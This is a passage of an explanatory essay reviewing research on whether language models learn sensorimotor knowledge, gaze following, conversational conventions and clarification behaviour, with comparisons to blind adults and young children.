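Psychologists have asked thousands of people questions such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same kind of question about 4,442 words. Seven of the 18 rating scales were for qualities not directly about the body, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine. Six were for senses, and five were for actions with body parts such as the hand or foot.

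Two people don't give identical ratings either, so the researchers asked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as one person agrees with another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model fell short:

| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the body | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
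| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Xu and colleagues think learning from images helped GPT-4. In an early version of their study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with people's ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage was largest on the scales most related to vision. But Gemini had also learned from images, and it didn't reach the human level for any sense. GPT-4 may also have differed from GPT-3.5 in size and in other ways that OpenAI didn't disclose. It is also unclear which models had learned from images, because another group describes a GPT-4 from June 2023 as text-only, and Xu and colleagues finished collecting their ratings that month.

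A fairer test compares a text-only model with a vision-language model built from it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 written questions about the physical world, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder. Across four pairs of models, adding vision raised accuracy by an average of only 2.32 percentage points. Model size mattered much more. The text-only Qwen2 scored 49 percent with 7 billion parameters and 62 percent with 72 billion. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 percent, and people scored 86. Newer models may do better.

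Models can also improve on the ratings without any new sensory experience. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words. Before this training, its ratings of visual experience correlated slightly negatively with people's. Afterwards, its ratings of words in the test set correlated with people's at above 0.8 on seven of the 11 sensory and movement scales. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English words, and on the movement scales, for which it had received no ratings.

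A network can't learn what a rose smells like from numbers on a scale. The model trained on these ratings either had already learned a good deal about the senses and needed practice in expressing it, or learned general patterns in how people fill in such questionnaires. Practice in a question-and-answer format hardly helped with the ratings, so a low score partly reflects the form of the question. For the same reason, a high score after training doesn't show that the model understands smells as people do.

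### What comes to mind first

People can also list whatever a word brings to mind, and so choose what matters about it. For "art", someone might mention a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two such studies of abstract words with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, then checked whether the models mentioned each category for the same words as people did.

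In both studies, every model's average correlation with people was 0.38 or lower, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was above 0.9. The models gave more word associations than people and mentioned feelings and inner states less. On a separate task in which they rated words directly, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.87.

Part of the gap in the listing task comes from how the researchers measured it. They ran each model ten times, which is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people, and one person's answers wouldn't perfectly match a group's average either. But the models resembled each other more than they resembled people, so the difference isn't just random variation.

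Missing sensory data doesn't explain this result well, because novels and letters are full of feelings, and the models could rate emotional content when asked. Post-training explains some of it. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models' answers were moderately closer to people's before post-training, although those versions needed examples in the prompt, which may have influenced their answers. A model trained as an assistant may treat a request for associations as a request for a definition.

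The studies also differ on what language alone can provide. Qiu (2025) reports that predicting language can produce structured, human-like concepts that match both people's judgments and patterns of brain activity. This finding is compatible with the listing results if a model can represent how concepts are related and still mention different things about them.

### What blind adults know about seeing

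People blind from birth also learn words like "sparkle" without seeing what they refer to. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, asked 25 blind and 22 sighted adults to rate up to 2,041 pairs of verbs each for similarity in meaning. For verbs about seeing and light, the two groups' answers were indistinguishable. The blind adults knew that peeking is brief and staring is prolonged, and that a blaze is brighter than a glow.

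Blind people know less than sighted people about some visual facts. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had blind and sighted people sort animals by appearance. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape but only 0.35 for color. Yet sighted people found color easiest to put into words, so if blind people learned mainly by memorizing descriptions, they should have done best on color. Kim and colleagues think blind people instead infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings.

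Blind people reason about color much as sighted people do. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes a later study in which sighted people said polar bears are white to blend in with the snow. Quite a few blind people said they are black to absorb heat, which is wrong but makes sense. Both groups also heard about invented objects from a remote island, such as a spiky green gem, and made the same judgments about whether another object of the same kind would be the same color.

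Language models tend to have the opposite strengths. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) that GPT-4 gives "pink" as the color of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, whereas in one study only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. A model can store an enormous number of such facts from text. In their own experiment, they asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colors various objects were likely to have. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for things like a fairy-tale book, whose colors serve a purpose, than for things like an instruction manual.

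The objects came in pairs of similar shape, so the researchers could also compare how much more colorful each group thought one object in a pair was than the other. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.60 with blind people's and at 0.23 with sighted people's, though the second correlation wasn't statistically reliable. Blind and sighted people's differences correlated at 0.51. Blind people explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as using bright colors to grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but it also said of instruction manuals that "most I've seen" have a base color. People write this sort of thing, so we can't learn much from the remark about how the model reached its answer.

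One of the scales that gave GPT-3.5 trouble measures how strongly people associate words with vision. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* found no difference between blind and sighted people on that scale, though blind people associated most kinds of things more strongly with touch. People can therefore learn a great deal about what others see without seeing it, and blind people learn some of this in conversation. According to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*, participants in an earlier study said they had learned about colors from chance remarks about rubies and sunsets, and from discussions of how to dress "to please the sighted public".

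Blind adults have their other senses as well as social interaction, so comparing them with language models can't isolate the effects of joint attention. The comparison does weaken the idea that models fall short on visual words simply because they haven't seen enough.

### Telling where someone is looking

Baldwin's 18-month-olds used a speaker's gaze to work out which toy a new name belonged to. A vision-language model can use gaze this way only if it can tell where a person in a picture is looking. In a pilot for *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), 94 of 111 models did no better than guessing at this, while people were almost always right. The main study used 1,360 other pictures and found that models tended to go by which way the head was turned instead of by the eyes.

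In 2007, Tomasello and colleagues compared how apes and infants of 12 and 18 months responded to an adult who turned only the head, only the eyes, or both upward. The apes mostly followed the head, and the infants mostly followed the eyes. Tomasello and colleagues suggested that the whites of human eyes evolved to make it easier for people to cooperate.

A model may go by the head simply because it can learn to match photographs with their captions without using the eyes. In most photographs, the head and eyes point roughly the same way, the eyes take up very little of the picture, and the caption doesn't mention where anyone is looking. *VL4Gaze* (2025) supports this explanation. It describes gaze as underexplored in vision-language models and introduces a large set of questions about it. Models did much better after training on these questions, so their architecture doesn't seem to have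 been the main obstacle.

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may be able to follow gaze. But the tests show that a model could learn a lot about pictures without learning this skill. A child has more reason to learn it, because following her father's eyes helps her find out what he is talking about. The lack of joint attention may therefore be part of why these models didn't learn to follow gaze, even if suitable pictures and questions can make up for it.

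Models can also behave like people in tasks involving gaze without doing what people do. In 1999, Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed people a picture of a boy with a cake and some toys. When people heard "The boy will eat", they looked at the cake before hearing the word "cake", because it was the only thing he could eat. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used CLIP, the model trained on images and captions, to calculate how much each part of a picture contributed to the picture's match with the words. These scores predicted where people preferred to look in similar experiments.

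CLIP has no eyes and doesn't wait for the rest of the sentence. The researchers say that correlations in its training data could produce the effect. People may also rely partly on the association between eating and cake. We can therefore conclude little about a learner's understanding from where it looks, which is also a problem for studies of infants.

None of these tests repeats Baldwin's experiment. To do that, researchers could show the model a speaker looking at one of two unfamiliar objects, supply an invented name, and later ask which object the name belongs to. Even a model with a perfect score would be using the speaker's gaze only as a bystander.

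### Settling on a name

Partners in joint attention can rely on what they have already done together. In a 1986 experiment, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people who couldn't see each other arrange abstract figures. One speaker first described a figure at length as a person ice skating with both arms out in front. By the sixth round, the speaker called it "the ice skater". On average, speakers used about 41 words per figure at first and eight by the end.

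Psychologists call such a task a repeated reference game, and the partners' agreement about how to describe something a conceptual pact. Pacts are tied to particular people. In 2003, Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan found that listeners were slower to find an object when a familiar partner gave it a new name than when a new partner used that name. Danielle Matthews, Elena Lieven and Tomasello later found a similar effect in children of three and five.

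Early tests with models gave mixed results. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) found that some models could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but didn't shorten their own unless the researchers pressed them to. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) had two copies of GPT-5 play together. People shortened their descriptions by the second mention, while the agents hardly did.

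The agents still succeeded at the game, and partners used similar wording. To find out whether they had formed pacts, the researchers compared real partners with made-up pairs of players who had never met. If partners had agreed on names, their wording should have been more alike than that of the made-up pairs, but it wasn't. Two copies of one model already tend to describe a figure similarly, so they have less need to agree on a name. The study also didn't pair agents with people, and its agents had fewer chances to refer to the same thing again.

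A long description isn't necessarily a mistake, either. It works with any partner, and producing it takes a model no effort that it would want to avoid. To see how a different reward could change this, suppose a speaker earns 1 point when the listener chooses correctly and loses 0.02 points for every word. With invented success rates, its average scores would be:

| Description | Listener chooses correctly | Average score |
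|---|---|---|
| 20 words, first round | 95% | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
| 2 words, first round | 50% | 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 |
| 20 words, later round | 95% | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
| 2 words, later round | 90% | 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 |

When a speaker is rewarded for success and penalized for each word, the best strategy is to give a full description first and a short name later. The penalty gives the speaker a reason to shorten its description, but without the reward it would do best by saying nothing. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained models on simulated games using both the reward and the penalty. When these models then played with people, they shortened their messages by up to 41 percent over the course of a game, while their partners chose correctly more often. Training with only the reward or only the penalty didn't work.

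*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports a similar result from training on examples of natural human conversation. The models became better at shortening their descriptions in reference games, although they hadn't trained on such games. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to be the main reason that models keep repeating themselves. Models can learn to be brief from simulated partners or from records of other people's conversations.

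A model may learn to shorten its descriptions without tracking what its partner knows. It could follow a rule such as "use fewer words for anything already described", which works as long as there is only one partner. A better test would add a third person after the others had settled on the short description "the ice skater". A speaker who keeps track of common ground should go back to a fuller description for the newcomer, even though the phrase has already been used several times.

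### Checking that the other person has understood

People also build common ground by asking questions such as "What did you mean by that?" and by showing that they understood. Researchers on conversation call this "grounding", a term that elsewhere means the link between words and the world. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Omar Shaikh and colleagues gave models conversations in which an expert, such as a teacher, was helping someone. The models were about three quarters less likely than the experts to ask for clarification, follow up or acknowledge what the other person had said.

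That study tested models such as GPT-3.5, which are now old. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh and others then examined records of real conversations. The models asked for clarification about a third as often as people did and followed up about a sixteenth as often. Misunderstandings early in a conversation also made later trouble more likely. The records date from 2024 or earlier, and people may not expect a chatbot to ask questions, since they can reword the request themselves. Still, the difference is large, and parents of toddlers clarify and follow up all the time.

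Training on people's preferences may make language models less likely to ask what a user means. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, and 70 percent of users intend the first. A model that immediately answers the first meaning will satisfy those users, while a model that asks which meaning they intended has not yet satisfied anyone. A rater who sees only the next message may therefore prefer the immediate answer, even if asking would have led to a better conversation. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2023 that training on preference data of this kind made a model less likely to ask questions and check understanding.
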